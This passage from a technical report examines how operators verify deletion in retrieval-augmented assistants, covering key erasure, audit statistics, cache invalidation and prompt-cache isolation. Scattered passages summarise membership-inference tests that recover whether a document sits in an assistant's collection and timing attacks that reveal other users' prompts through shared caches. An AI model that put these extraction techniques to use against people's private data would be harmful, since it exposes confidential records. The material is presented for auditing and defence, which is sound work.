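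The keys need backups, because losing them by accident would destroy the whole index. A key that survives in a backup can still unlock the memo, so erasure is complete only when the last backup of that key is deleted. This is fairly easy to arrange because keys are small. A 256-bit key takes 32 bytes, so a million of them fit into 32 MB. An operator could keep key backups for a few days and data backups for a year, and base the promised time limit for erasure on the shorter period.

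Logs allow a simpler arrangement, because operators usually delete them by age. Stahlberg and colleagues propose a chain of keys for a database's transaction log, in which each key is a hash of the one before (Kₙ = H(Kₙ₋₁)). Anyone who holds a key can compute all later ones but none of the earlier ones. The system stores only the key of the oldest entry it still needs. To erase everything before entry 5,000, it replaces the stored key with K₅₀₀₀.

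The same chain could cover an assistant's log of questions and retrieved passages, provided that every entry expires after the same period. However, it can't delete an entry without also deleting every older one. If Joan Pike asks the firm to erase yesterday's question about her operation, the firm needs a separate key for that entry or has to wait until it expires.

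## Audits that question the assistant after a deletion

Most people who want to check a deletion can't read the database's raw files. Joan Pike can only ask the assistant questions, or get someone with an account to ask them. To judge the answers, an auditor needs a standard for correct deletion. The usual one in research is that the assistant should behave as if nobody had ever added the record.

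After a deletion, the assistant should respond as if it had never received the deleted information, which sometimes means answering rather than declining. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, gives the example of a user who tells an assistant about a road bike, a mountain bike and a commuter bike, later mentions buying a fourth, and then asks it to forget that update. When asked how many bikes the user has, the assistant should now say "three". Answering "four" or refusing to discuss bicycles fails the standard.

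### The never-added standard

Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, turn this standard into a definition by comparing two runs of the same system. In the real run, a person gives data to an operator and later has it deleted. In the ideal run, that person stays silent throughout. Everyone else can use the system as they like, and may even try to catch the operator out. At the end, a test D examines the operator's stored state M and everything V that the other users have seen, and outputs 1 or 0. The operator complies if, for every test D,

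|Pr[D(M_real, V_real) = 1] − Pr[D(M_ideal, V_ideal) = 1]| ≤ ε,

where ε is negligibly small. If ε is 0, no test can distinguish the two runs at all.

The stored state includes more than the record. If a system keeps files side by side, for example, a gap can reveal the size of a deleted file. V makes the definition stricter still. Once the assistant has told the director about Joan Pike's operation, the firm can't comply by deleting the memo, because the director would not have seen that answer in the ideal run. Garg and colleagues accept that an operator who wants to comply must not reveal the data to anyone else. They also offer a conditional version for operators who pass data to a company that deletes it on request. This version would suit a firm that rents its vector database.

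The definition is meant for honest operators who want to know whether their own system deletes properly. Garg and colleagues note that an operator can't in general prove a deletion to anyone else, because a dishonest operator could keep a secret copy. Auditors can therefore expose a failed deletion by questioning the assistant, but they can't confirm that every copy is gone.

A standard that forbids showing data to other users rules out most workplace assistants. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022) raise this objection in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, using the example of a public bulletin board, where people post messages for others to read. They propose a weaker standard called deletion-as-control. The operator may use the data freely until the user deletes it. After that, the operator's stored state must be one that could plausibly have arisen from the other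 users' messages alone, exactly as they sent them. If Bob copied Alice's post into his own, Bob's post can stay after Alice deletes hers.

Under this standard, the building firm may keep a message the director typed, such as "Joan Pike is away for an operation, so draft a new rota". But it has to delete the assistant's earlier answer about the operation, because the assistant could not have written it without the memo.

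In 2001, Naor and Teague's *Anti-persistence* described history-independent data structures, whose contents in memory don't reveal their history, such as the order of insertions and deletions. A list that adds each new name at the end shows who joined first, but an alphabetical list without gaps is history independent because the same names always produce the same list. Weak history independence protects against someone who sees the memory once, and strong history independence protects against someone who sees it several times.

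The links in an HNSW graph depend on the order in which the vectors arrived and on random choices, so deleting a memo normally doesn't leave the graph the system would have built if it had never received the memo. An operator can get that graph by rebuilding it from the surviving documents, in their original order and with the same random seed.

### Why comparing before with after always finds a difference

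Someone who saw the system before and after a deletion can notice even a perfect one. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, describe a service that publishes the exact sum of its users' numbers. When Alice leaves, anyone who noted the old sum can subtract the new one and learn Alice's number. The deletion is still perfect, since the new sum is exactly what the service would have published without her.

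The same thing happens in search. Suppose the memo was the first of five results for "Who is off sick in June?" After the deletion, the other four move up and a new document takes fifth place. Anyone who kept the old list can see which document is gone. The deletion also reveals something about the new fifth result, which nobody deleted and which was previously out of view. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues give a similar example in which removing one person's number makes another person's number the median.

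In *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers that give each new item the label of the closest stored example, which is close to what a vector index does. Someone who could query the system before and after a deletion could often reconstruct the deleted example, even when the operator had retrained perfectly without it. In a theoretical case with random strings of zeros and ones, that person could recover virtually the whole example. A query's nearest match changes only if that match was the deleted example, so the queries whose matches change surround the missing example.

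The threat model in *Forget Unlearning* (2022) excludes comparisons of the system before and after a deletion because they rely on information published before the deletion request. Auditors also have reason to avoid these comparisons, because they detect correct deletions as well as faulty ones. The useful comparison is between the system after the deletion and one that never had the record.

*Deletion You Can Check* (2026), which concerns deletion from a model's weights, also recommends that auditors test a measure on a case where the right answer is known before using it to judge a deletion. If the measure indicates a failure for a system that never held the data, auditors can't use it to judge any deletion.

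### Comparing with a twin that never had the record

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of matching assistants with long-term memory. In each test, one assistant received a message containing an invented secret code, wrote a summary of its memory and then deleted the message. The other went through the same steps with a neutral message. The researchers then asked both, "What is my …?", with the name of the code filled in. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the model, the first assistant gave the exact deleted code in about two thirds of cases and the second never did, so guessing can't explain the result.

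The codes had survived in the summaries. The benchmark creates its summaries by joining the stored messages word for word, and deleting a message leaves them unchanged. The two-thirds figure therefore shows that one ordinary question can often recover a surviving copy, but it doesn't measure how often real assistants leave one. When Saleh and colleagues removed or rebuilt every summary whose recorded sources included the deleted message, they recovered no codes in the settings they tested.

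In another experiment, memory held only the three parts of each code in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them. Three models reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases, although a search of the files for the complete code would have found nothing.

The study also shows how an audit can miss a leak. The models were instructed to put their answer in one field, but the scoring program read another, so it counted some replies that contained the secret as failures to recover it. An auditor should keep the full replies and search the whole of each one for the fact.

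Ramesh also used a control that had never stored the record, and sampled up to 200 replies to each question because a deleted fact may appear only occasionally. This study edited the vectors a model computes from a conversation, rather than a search index. The edited model revealed fewer deleted answers than one that was only told to forget. But a statistical attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never stored the record, because the deleted exchange may already have influenced the vectors for later parts of the conversation.

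### An audit with 1,000 questions

In *Deletion Isn't Enough*, Tavakoli and Sanderson (2026) audited a complete RAG system. One reason they give for needing such audits is a report that OpenAI's file search returned snippets from a deleted file. Their system combined BM25, a standard keyword search method, with the language model LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. It answered questions from Wikipedia pages, some of which they treated as revoked.

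The audit ran the same questions on the system in three states: the original system, the system with the revoked pages deleted and the index rebuilt, and the system with the original index but revoked pages filtered out of the results. It used 1,000 questions about revoked facts and 8,268 lawful questions, whose supporting pages remained permitted.

| | Before | After deletion and reindexing | With a filter |
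|---|---|---|---|
| Revoked fact disclosed | 17.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 95% interval for disclosure | 14.7% to 19.7% | 0.2% to 1.4% | 0.5% to 2.0% |
| Refusals | 12.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| Non-refusals that cite a source | 64.0% | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Search quality on lawful questions | 52.3 | 52.7 | 40.4 |

Both methods removed most disclosures. The difference between them, five answers against ten, could easily be chance. Part of the improvement came from the assistant refusing more often. If the refusal rates refer to the same 1,000 questions, as the widths of their intervals suggest, disclosures fell by 165 after the deletion while refusals rose by 145. Tavakoli and Sanderson count a refusal as no leak, but they report refusals separately so that an assistant can't appear safe by refusing everything.

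Before the deletion, when the pages were still in the index, the assistant disclosed the fact in only 17% of cases. An answer that doesn't disclose a fact is therefore weak evidence that its record is no longer in the index.

After the researchers removed the pages and rebuilt the index, it matched one that had never contained them. The deletion therefore met the never-added standard, although the assistant's five later disclosures violated answer non-disclosure.

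A model may still state a fact when it can no longer retrieve the record containing it. It may have learned the fact in training, which is likely for facts from Wikipedia. Another page may contain the fact, or several pages may together imply it. The auditor's question can also contain the answer. If the auditor asks, "Was X born in 1950?", a model that guesses "yes" has confirmed the year. Tavakoli and Sanderson describe a case in which an assistant was asked about a birthplace and gave the revoked answer without citing anything, although search had returned only permitted pages.

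To find out why the assistant still gives a deleted fact, an auditor can ask the question again with search switched off. If the model still gives the fact, its weights are the likely source, and deleting more documents won't help. If it doesn't, the auditor should read the passages that search returned the first time. At the building firm, the source is more likely to be the e-mail to payroll than the weights, because companies don't usually train the model on their private documents.

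Tavakoli and Sanderson describe one simple setup, chosen so that others could reproduce it. They call its results illustrative and don't present their figures as stable estimates for other systems.

### Did the filter really harm search?

The fall in search quality from 52.3 to 40.4 is harder to explain, since deletion and filtering leave the same pages available. The score is the mean reciprocal rank multiplied by 100. A question's reciprocal rank is 1 if the first correct page is at the top of the results, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, with 0 if no correct page is in the top ten.

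Tavakoli and Sanderson attribute the fall to "rank substitution", in which weaker permitted pages move up to replace the revoked ones, but this can't lower the score. Suppose a correct page ranks r-th before filtering, with v revoked pages above it. Removing those pages moves it to rank r − v, which is no worse than before, and any weaker pages that enter the list rank below it. If the system leaves the gaps empty instead, the correct page keeps its old rank.

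A filter that removes only revoked pages should therefore score at least 52.3. The deletion result fits this reasoning because it rose slightly to 52.7, although reindexing also changes the word statistics that BM25 uses. The fall to 40.4 probably has another cause, such as a filter that also blocked permitted pages or a difference in how the researchers scored the filtered lists, so it isn't good evidence that filtering harms lawful searches.

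Filtering out deleted vectors can worsen the results of a vector search. An HNSW search examines only a limited number of candidates, and if most of them are deleted, few useful results remain after filtering. *Beyond Output Filtering* (2026) tested this with the FAISS library by deleting half to nine tenths of the vectors, concentrated in one region. Compared with filtering, a method that skipped deleted vectors and repaired the links between the others raised the share of correct results by 4.3 to 42.2 percentage points. When the deletions were random, the two methods did about equally well.

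The study also found that, with 70% of the vectors deleted, the search still calculated distances to deleted vectors in all 100 queries examined. An auditor can't discover this by questioning the assistant, because the filter kept those vectors out of the results. The alternative method records which vectors are scored for each query, and an independent checker can compare that record with the list of deletions. An operator who wants to promise that the system no longer uses a deleted embedding needs evidence of this kind.

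### "Ghost Echoes" and the changed search results

*Ghost Echoes* examines whether a deleted record still influences search after it disappears from the results. The researchers first checked that deletion worked at the interface. They deleted 18 records in each of five vector databases and repeated this with three random seeds. For each deleted record, they reran a query that had previously ranked it first. In all 270 trials, the deleted record did not appear in the top 40 results. This is good evidence that deletion excludes records from search, at least for the queries they used.

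The researchers then measured how far the results had moved, mainly in ChromaDB with 500 invented patient records. They averaged the embeddings of the top five results before and after the deletion and took the distance between the two averages. The median distance was 0.1522 when they deleted the target record and 0.0412 when they deleted a record from the same cluster but outside the top five. Deleting the target caused the larger shift in 53 of 54 comparisons. They concluded that the record had a lasting effect on the links around it.

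The measure compares before with after, so it includes the record's proper departure from the results. Let x be the embedding of the deleted record and n that of the record that takes the free place. If the other four results stay the same, the two averages differ by exactly

‖x − n‖ / 5.

This isn't zero even in an exhaustive search that uses no graph. A value of 0.1522 means x and n are 0.761 apart, which for vectors of length 1 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.71. That similarity would be unremarkable between two patient records on related subjects, so an ordinary replacement could produce the whole effect.

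In the paper's worked example, the result [0.9, 0.2] disappears from the top three, [0.5, 0.6] replaces it, and the other two remain. The paper attributes the resulting shift of 0.188 to distorted links, but the replacement alone accounts for all of it.

The control doesn't solve this, because the researchers chose its record from outside the top five. Deleting that record wouldn't change the top five in an exact search, so there would be no shift. The control's 0.0412 may therefore be better evidence of disturbed links than the larger figure, especially since the shift was zero when the researchers deleted nothing. A fairer control would delete a different record from the top five.

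The researchers also rebuilt the index from scratch without the deleted record, and the shift remained 0.1522. They interpret this as evidence that rebuilding can't restore the layout the index would have had without the record. But a new graph built only from the surviving records contains no links made for the missing one. Unless the rebuild reused part of the old graph, the result is equivalent to an index that never held the record, apart from differences in insertion order and random choices. A measure that gives this index the same score as the allegedly damaged one fails the check that *Deletion You Can Check* recommends.

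The result for the proposed repair is also hard to interpret. The repair saves the neighbouring links before each insertion and restores them when the record is deleted. The paper reports that this reduced the shift from 0.1522 to 0.0012, or by 99.21%. If both shifts were measured the same way, x and n would have to be only 0.006 apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.99998. The replacement would then be almost identical to the deleted record, which is implausible when each record contains its own alias and personal details. Perhaps the repaired system still returned the deleted record, or the researchers compared the repaired index with a different reference. If that reference was an index that had never held the record, 0.0012 would be a good result, but it would not be directly comparable with 0.1522.

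Another experiment has a similar weakness. The researchers added 2,500 records close to a deleted one, and search quality for the original neighbourhood fell from 1.00 to 0.00. They attribute the drop to the damaged links, but 2,500 similar new records could also fill the top five results in an undamaged index.

Deleted vectors may still influence later searches. *Ghost Vectors* found this in a FAISS test that compared a soft-deleted index with one that lacked the deleted vectors. To test the claim in *Ghost Echoes* properly, an auditor would build two indexes in the same order and with the same seed, leaving a record out of one and deleting it from the other. Any difference between their results would then come from the record having once been in the index. Repeating the test with other seeds would show how much results vary by chance.

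### Testing whether a document is still in the collection

Membership inference tests use an assistant's answers to assess whether a particular document is in its collection. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* explains that a system tends to answer more accurately and consistently when its collection contains the relevant document. Researchers usually present these tests as attacks on privacy, but an auditor could use them to check whether a document that should have been deleted is still in the collection.

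*Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called MEntA, which starts from a copy of the document. A program writes several broad questions that the document would answer, and the tester asks the assistant those questions. Another model splits each answer into claims and checks whether each claim follows from the document. Supported claims raise the score, and "I don't know" lowers it. A total above a chosen threshold counts as evidence that the document is present.

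MEntA reached an AUC of up to 0.991 on collections of medical and scientific texts, using five questions per document. An AUC of 0.991 means a document in the collection scores higher than one outside it in 99.1% of randomly chosen pairs, while guessing would give 50%. The Interrogation Attack, a 2025 method that normally asks about 30 yes-or-no questions per document, reached 0.915. *E-MIA* (2026) similarly turns details of a document into exam questions in four formats.

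These tests could find copies that a lookup by identifier misses, such as chunks that an operator has re-embedded under new identifiers. They could also help a regulator or a customer who has no access to the index. Nguyen and colleagues designed MEntA to avoid detection, but this matters less in an authorised audit, where the auditor can ask directly whether a sentence appears in the retrieved text.

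However, the tester needs a copy of the document. Joan Pike may never have seen the memo about her, and the firm would have to keep a copy of the memo to check that it had deleted the original. The test can also wrongly indicate that the memo is present if another document, such as the payroll e-mail, answers the same questions. The reported results compare documents inside a collection with documents outside it, so they don't show how well the test works after a deletion that leaves summaries or cached answers behind.

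Even a test with a high AUC can produce many false alarms, depending on the threshold the auditor chooses. If the threshold wrongly flags 1% of absent documents, checking 1,000 correct deletions produces about ten false alarms. The auditor has to set the threshold using documents known to be present or absent in the same system. Even then, a negative result means only that this test found no sign of the document. *Deletion You Can Check* makes the same point about models, where a stronger attack might still succeed.

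### How many questions are enough

Suppose an auditor asks 1,000 independent questions and finds no leak. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence makes that chance 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

If 1,000 questions produce no leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. For n questions without a leak, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. An operator therefore needs about 3,000 leak-free questions to show a rate below 0.1%, and about 30,000 to show a rate below 0.01%. Tavakoli and Sanderson warn that a rate of 0.5% to 1% can be catastrophic in a widely used system and still go undetected in a small test.

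The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If the auditor asks about each of 100 facts in ten wordings, the ten answers about one fact will often agree. In the worst case, the test provides only as much evidence as 100 independent questions, and the limit rises to about 3%. The result also applies only to questions like those in the test, so it doesn't cover someone who tries repeatedly to extract one particular fact.

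The limit is higher still for the share of deleted records that remain in the system, because a surviving record doesn't always produce a leak. If a share r of the deleted records has survived, and a question about a surviving record discloses its fact with probability s, the leak rate is r × s. In Tavakoli and Sanderson's test, s was about 0.17 before the deletion, when all the records were present. With that value, if an auditor asks one question about each of 1,000 deleted records and finds no leak, r could still be as high as 0.003/0.17, or about 1.8%, which is 18 of the 1,000 records.

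An auditor checking for a single deleted memo has to ask about it repeatedly. If each question had an independent 17% chance of revealing a surviving copy, 17 questions without a leak would give 95% confidence, since 0.83¹⁷ is about 0.04. In practice, the questions are not independent, and some copies may turn up only in response to an unusual wording.

To measure s for its own assistant, the firm can add an invented memo to the system, such as one about a fictitious employee's leave, ask a set of questions and count the disclosures, then delete the memo and ask again. Because the fact is invented, it can't come from the model's training or from the payroll e-mail, although the model could still guess a simple detail. The test checks whether the deletion process works on the new memo, but copies of Joan Pike's memo may remain in places the test memo never reached.

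## Keeping cached answers in step with their sources

A cached answer can disclose Joan Pike's operation even when the memo is no longer in the index, because the assistant reuses the answer without searching. Web engineers have long had the same problem with cached copies of database records. They call removing or replacing outdated copies "cache invalidation".

### Four methods of invalidation

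The simplest method is a time to live (TTL), after which an entry expires without any message from the source. Until then, the cache serves the old value even if the source has changed. Uber found that TTLs alone weren't good enough for its database cache, because engineers were tempted to lengthen them to get more use out of the cache, which then served more outdated values. Expiry also doesn't erase an entry by itself. *Scaling Memcache at Facebook* (Nishtala, Fugal and colleagues, 2013) describes how memcached, an open-source cache, can keep an expired entry in memory until someone requests it or it becomes the least recently used item.

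With an explicit purge, the program that changes a record also sends the cache a message to delete its copy. The message can get lost, or the program can crash after changing the record but before sending the message. Dropbox describes a similar crash between updating storage and updating the cache. Purging before the change doesn't solve this, because another program may find the copy missing, fetch the old record and cache it again. Facebook therefore sent purges from the database's log of changes, so that it could replay any that went missing.

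A third method puts a version number in the cache key. When an edit changes the key from "memo 17, version 3" to "memo 17, version 4", readers look up the new key and no longer find the old entry. But the old entry stays in the cache until it expires or is removed to make room. Readers also have to know the current version number, and a reader who gets it from an outdated copy will look up the old entry.

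The last method is to check the source on every read. Before reusing an answer, the assistant checks that the memo still exists in the file store and is unchanged. An ordinary cache loses much of its speed this way, but an assistant's cache saves a model call that takes seconds, so a check of a few milliseconds adds little delay. The check can still miss a recent change if it reads a copy of the database that lags behind the original. When the source is unreachable, the operator can either accept a slower service or return an unchecked answer, and must accept the slower service to guarantee deletion.

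### When a slow reader restores a deleted value

Even a prompt purge can miss an answer that the model is still writing. Suppose the director asks about the harbour site at 10:00:00. The cache has no answer, so the assistant retrieves the memo's chunks and the model starts writing. At 10:00:01, the head of personnel deletes the memo. The system removes the chunks from the index and looks for cached answers based on them to purge, but finds none. At 10:00:03, the model finishes and the assistant caches its answer. The purge is already over, so the answer stays in the cache until its TTL ends.

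Facebook prevented this race with leases. When a program doesn't find an item, memcached gives it a 64-bit token tied to that item, and the program has to present the token when it stores the value. A purge cancels the token, so memcached rejects a value that the program read before the purge. An assistant's cache stores the answer under the director's question, but the purge identifies the memo, so the lease would have to cover every document the search returned.

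The race is also more likely in an assistant. Nishtala and colleagues report that a program with a lease typically stored its value within a few milliseconds. A language model can take about three seconds to write an answer, so there is roughly a thousand times as long for a deletion to happen before the answer is cached.

Another defence is to give each entry a version number and let only newer data replace it. Meta (2022) points out that this fails if the cache has already dropped the newer entry to save space, because the cache then has no version number to compare with older data that arrives late. Deletion causes the same problem, which Uber avoids by writing a marker in place of the deleted entry. The marker has to last longer than the slowest answer in progress. Facebook blocked old values from returning to newly started caches for two seconds after a delete, which would be too short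 for a model that takes three seconds to answer.

A cached entry can have the wrong version number. Meta traced one permanent error to a cache that read an old value, then read the new version number after a write had changed both. A later clean-up command removed only entries with older version numbers, so the old value stayed in the cache. An assistant could make the same mistake if it retrieved a document's text and version number separately, so it needs to read both in one step.

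### How often invalidation fails

Nishtala and colleagues sampled one in a million deletes over 30 days and checked repeatedly whether the item was still in any of Facebook's caches. They reported separate results for the region with the main database and for other regions, whose databases receive changes later.

Meta's later monitor, Polaris, receives the same invalidation messages as a cache server and then queries each copy of the cache as an ordinary client would. If a copy returns an older version, Polaris checks again and reports an error if the mismatch persists after a set time, such as one, five or ten minutes. Meta used it on TAO, a distributed cache that serves more than a quadrillion queries a day. Over several years, the share of cache writes that were consistent within five minutes rose from 99.9999% to 99.99999999%.

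| Measurement | Time allowed | Success rate | Expected failures per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook memcache, main region | 1 second | 99.99% | 100,000 |
| Facebook memcache, main region | 1 hour | 99.999% | 10,000 |
| Facebook memcache, other regions | 1 second | 99.9% | 1,000,000 |
| Facebook memcache, other regions | 10 minutes | 99.99% | 100,000 |
| TAO, earlier | 5 minutes | 99.9999% | 1,000 |
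| TAO, 2022 | 5 minutes | 99.99999999% | 0.1 |

The table doesn't show a single trend, because the two systems differ and the first four rows count deletes while the last two count writes. The memcache figures may also understate the failure rate, because only 4% of Facebook's deletes found anything to remove. If the sample had the same mix, the 100,000 failures in the first row came from about 40 million deletes that had something to remove, a failure rate of 0.25% instead of 0.01%.

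Few operators could demonstrate ten nines, because by the 3/n rule for tests without a failure, that takes about 30 billion successful checks. In a year, a firm that deletes 3,000 documents could demonstrate only about three nines. Polaris also starts from invalidation messages, so it would probably miss a change that produced no message. In an assistant, such changes include the deletions that an incremental sync misses. A monitor for a response cache should therefore take its list of deletions from the source system.

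### Recording which documents fed an answer

A cached database record usually has one source, but the answer about the harbour site may draw on the memo, a staff list and a site plan. To purge that answer, the system needs a record of which chunks it used for each answer.

Zeng and Jin (2026), in *FinCacheServe*, built such a record for an assistant that answers questions about companies' financial filings. The system stores each cached answer with the identifiers, hashes and versions of the passages used to produce it. A reverse index lists the answers that depend on each document, so the system can delete them when the document changes. In a test with 100,000 cached answers in an on-disk database, an update removed 16 answers on average, and 95% of updates finished within about 63 milliseconds.

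The system also compares the stored versions with the current ones before it reuses an answer. This should also catch a slow reader's answer that arrives too late for the purge, because its old version number won't match the current one, provided the answer is stored with the versions the model actually read.

The record should cover every passage in the prompt, whether or not the answer cites it, as in Ameur and colleagues' lineage rule. In Tavakoli and Sanderson's audit, 36% of the original system's answers cited no source. A purge would miss any such answers in the cache if the record listed only citations.

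Zeng and Jin ran 208 requests while filings changed. Their system produced no outdated outputs, while several caches without freshness checks produced 46 each. One of these caches relied on a time-to-live (TTL) limit and reused only 27 answers, so at least 19 of its outdated outputs were answers the model had just written, probably because the cache had also stored search results and gave the model old passages.

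An operator has to purge cached search results along with cached answers, because a model that receives a deleted passage can repeat what it contains. Zeng and Jin recorded one outdated output from a system that cached only search results. *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shah, 2026) overlooks this risk when it argues that reusing cached search results can't return a stale answer because the model still writes a new one.

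Zeng and Jin use one lock to put all changes to the record in a single order. They leave caches with several copies, or with copies in several regions, to further work. Facebook had its highest failure rates between regions, so Zeng and Jin's zero failure rate may not carry over to a large service.

### Caches that match similar questions

An exact cache reuses an answer only when the question is the same, while a semantic cache reuses one when the similarity between the questions' embeddings exceeds a threshold. "Who will run the harbour site in June?" and "Is Joan Pike away this summer?" could each have left an entry that mentions the operation. The operator can't list these entries by key without predicting every question that led to the memo. Searching the cache for questions similar to the memo would miss some, so a complete purge again depends on the reverse index.

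A cache that reuses answers for similar questions can return the wrong one, because similar questions sometimes need different answers. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, give the example of pausing a subscription and cancelling it. On their benchmarks, a loose fixed similarity threshold served wrong answers to 11–34% of requests, although a human check suggested that faulty labels had inflated the absolute rates. They also tested a second model that checks borderline matches before the cache serves them. At the same error rate, an off-the-shelf model raised the share of requests served from the cache by only 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points on one benchmark, and it did worse than a plain threshold on another. After they trained the same model on each dataset's own borderline cases, it beat the threshold in every comparison across three datasets. However,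 training made results worse on customer-support messages spanning several years, because the share of correct matches had shifted.

Other systems let the operator set an error budget, the largest share of all questions that may receive a wrong cached answer. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, tested budgets of 0.5%, 1% and 2% on five streams of questions. Fixed thresholds of 0.97 to 0.99 exceeded the budget in at least five of the 15 tests, by up to ten times. vCache, which learns a separate rule for each cached entry, stayed within budget in 14 tests. On three of the streams, however, it used only 12 to 55% of the permitted errors, so it sent the model many questions that the cache could have answered without exceeding the budget.

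Their own system, Surplus, shares evidence between paraphrases of a question. It checks a random sample of would-be cache answers by sending them to the model, and tightens its threshold when errors accumulate too fast. Surplus stayed within the budget in all 15 tests, and on the three streams in random order it served 40% more answers from the cache than vCache did.

An error budget limits the overall rate of wrong answers but guarantees nothing about a particular memo. With δ at 1%, a million questions can produce 10,000 wrong answers, and any number of them could concern Joan Pike. A forbidden answer may also not count as an error, because Xin and Abouelseoud's benchmarks treat a cached answer as correct if the old and new questions belong to the same labelled group, whatever has since happened to the documents. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented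 LLMs* (2026) therefore separately estimates the risk that a web page has changed since the system retrieved it.

Shah measured the effect of changed documents by altering numbers in them and asking earlier questions again, with 200 questions per test. A semantic cache without checks answered 35% of all questions incorrectly on one dataset and 51.5% on the other. The changes don't explain all of these errors. On the first dataset, the cache answered 15.5% of questions incorrectly even when the documents stayed the same, presumably because the model had been wrong the first time.

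Shah then allowed a cached answer to be reused only if the questions were similar, the search results overlapped, the document versions were unchanged, and the newly retrieved passages contained enough of the answer's words. Wrong cached answers fell to 0% of questions on the first dataset and 1.5% on the second, mainly because the checks blocked almost all reuse. The share of questions answered from the cache fell from 62% to 0.5% on the first dataset and from 56.5% to 2% on the second. That 2% was four answers, three of which were wrong.

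Zeng and Jin's system still avoided calling the model for 53% of requests. Its task was easier because questions about financial filings usually include a company, a period and a type of figure, which the cache can match exactly. Questions to a general workplace assistant rarely have such a regular form.

### Answers that reach the wrong user

The director is allowed to read the cached answer about Joan Pike, but most colleagues are not. If a site manager asks a similar question, a shared cache can return the director's answer without running the search, which is when permissions are checked. Giving each user a separate cache prevents this, but it lowers the hit rate, the share of questions the cache can answer, because an answer written for one user can no longer be reused for another.

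An operator can keep some sharing by using the record of sources. The cache serves answer a to user u only if

Sources(a) ⊆ Readable(u),

where Sources(a) is the set of documents that fed the answer and Readable(u) is the set that the user may read now. The four people with access to the memo can then share its answers, and if the director loses access, the next check fails without a purge. The rule works only with current permissions, which Google built its Zanzibar system to supply.

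Even if the cache withholds the answer, it may reveal that someone asked. Cached replies arrive faster than replies from a model, and *Mirage* (2026) reports that an attacker could use an unprotected shared semantic cache to learn whether anyone had asked about a topic.

Model providers also run prompt caches, which the operator doesn't control. A prompt cache stores the model's intermediate calculations for the start of a prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that the system reuses them when a later prompt begins with the same text. The model still writes a new answer each time, so a prompt cache can't return a deleted fact by itself. But the stored calculations may come from the memo's text, so the cache matters for storage erasure. If customers share the cache, a fast response can also reveal that someone else recently sent the same text.

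Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt from one account, sent another with the same beginning from a second account, and compared the second account's response times with those for new random prompts. Seven providers shared caches across all their users. After the researchers reported this, at least five made changes, including ending sharing between organisations and updating documentation.

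In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) found no cache sharing between accounts at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 when requests went directly to the providers. Sharing reappeared when requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards many customers' requests under its own account. Through the gateway, Groq reported cached text in all of its cross-account tests, and OpenAI did in 4.8% of its own. Fahey no longer detected sharing when customers supplied their own provider keys. *KeyPooling* (2026) describes the same loss of customer identity at other intermediaries and concludes that auditors have to test the whole path a request takes.

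The building firm would have a similar problem if its assistant sent every employee's questions under one company account. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) recommend separate caches for groups that shouldn't learn about each other's prompts. They show that disguising the speed of a cached response isn't enough, because the time saved still lets requests waiting behind it finish sooner.

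Providers differ in how long they keep these caches. Microsoft removes its standard prompt caches within an hour of their last use, and its extended ones last up to 24 hours. OpenAI gave the same one-hour limit when it introduced prompt caching, but its newer settings specify a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes by default or 12 hours on request. A deletion deadline depends on the maximum lifetime, so an operator should ask the provider for it.

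### How the delays add up

Suppose the index syncs with the file store every day at 9:00 and cached answers live for 24 hours. The head of personnel deletes the memo at 9:01 on Monday. At 8:59 on Tuesday, just before the next sync, the director asks about the harbour site, and the assistant finds the memo still in the index. It caches the answer until 8:59 on Wednesday, 47 hours and 58 minutes after the deletion.

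Let S be the longest time a deletion takes to reach the index and L the lifetime of a cached answer. An answer served at time t was written no earlier than t − L, from an index that reflected the source no earlier than t − L − S. A fact deleted at time 0 can therefore appear only until S + L, plus the few seconds the model needs to write. For a chain of n copies, each with a maximum delay dᵢ, the bound is

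D = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ.

An assistant that searches the web may have an extra copy in this chain, such as Bing's cached pages. The delay is often shorter than the maximum. If people ask a question so often that the cache always holds an answer, the delay averages about half the maximum, or 24 hours in this example.

The bound holds only if each answer's lifetime starts when the model writes it. If every reuse restarts the TTL, a popular answer can persist indefinitely. So can an answer that the assistant copies into its long-term memory, where the TTL no longer applies.

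Shortening L lowers the cache's hit rate. Suppose people ask a question at random times, on average λ times an hour. The cache reuses each answer the model writes λL times on average before the answer expires, so the hit rate is λL / (1 + λL). The table applies this formula to one question asked once an hour on average and another asked once a day.

| Time between syncs | Answer lifetime | Longest delay | Hit rate, hourly question | Hit rate, daily question |
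|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | 96% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 25 hours | 50% | 4% |
| 1 hour | 24 hours | 25 hours | 96% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours | 50% | 4% |
| 1 hour, with a purge | 24 hours | About 1 hour if the purge works, 25 if it fails | About 96% | About 50% |

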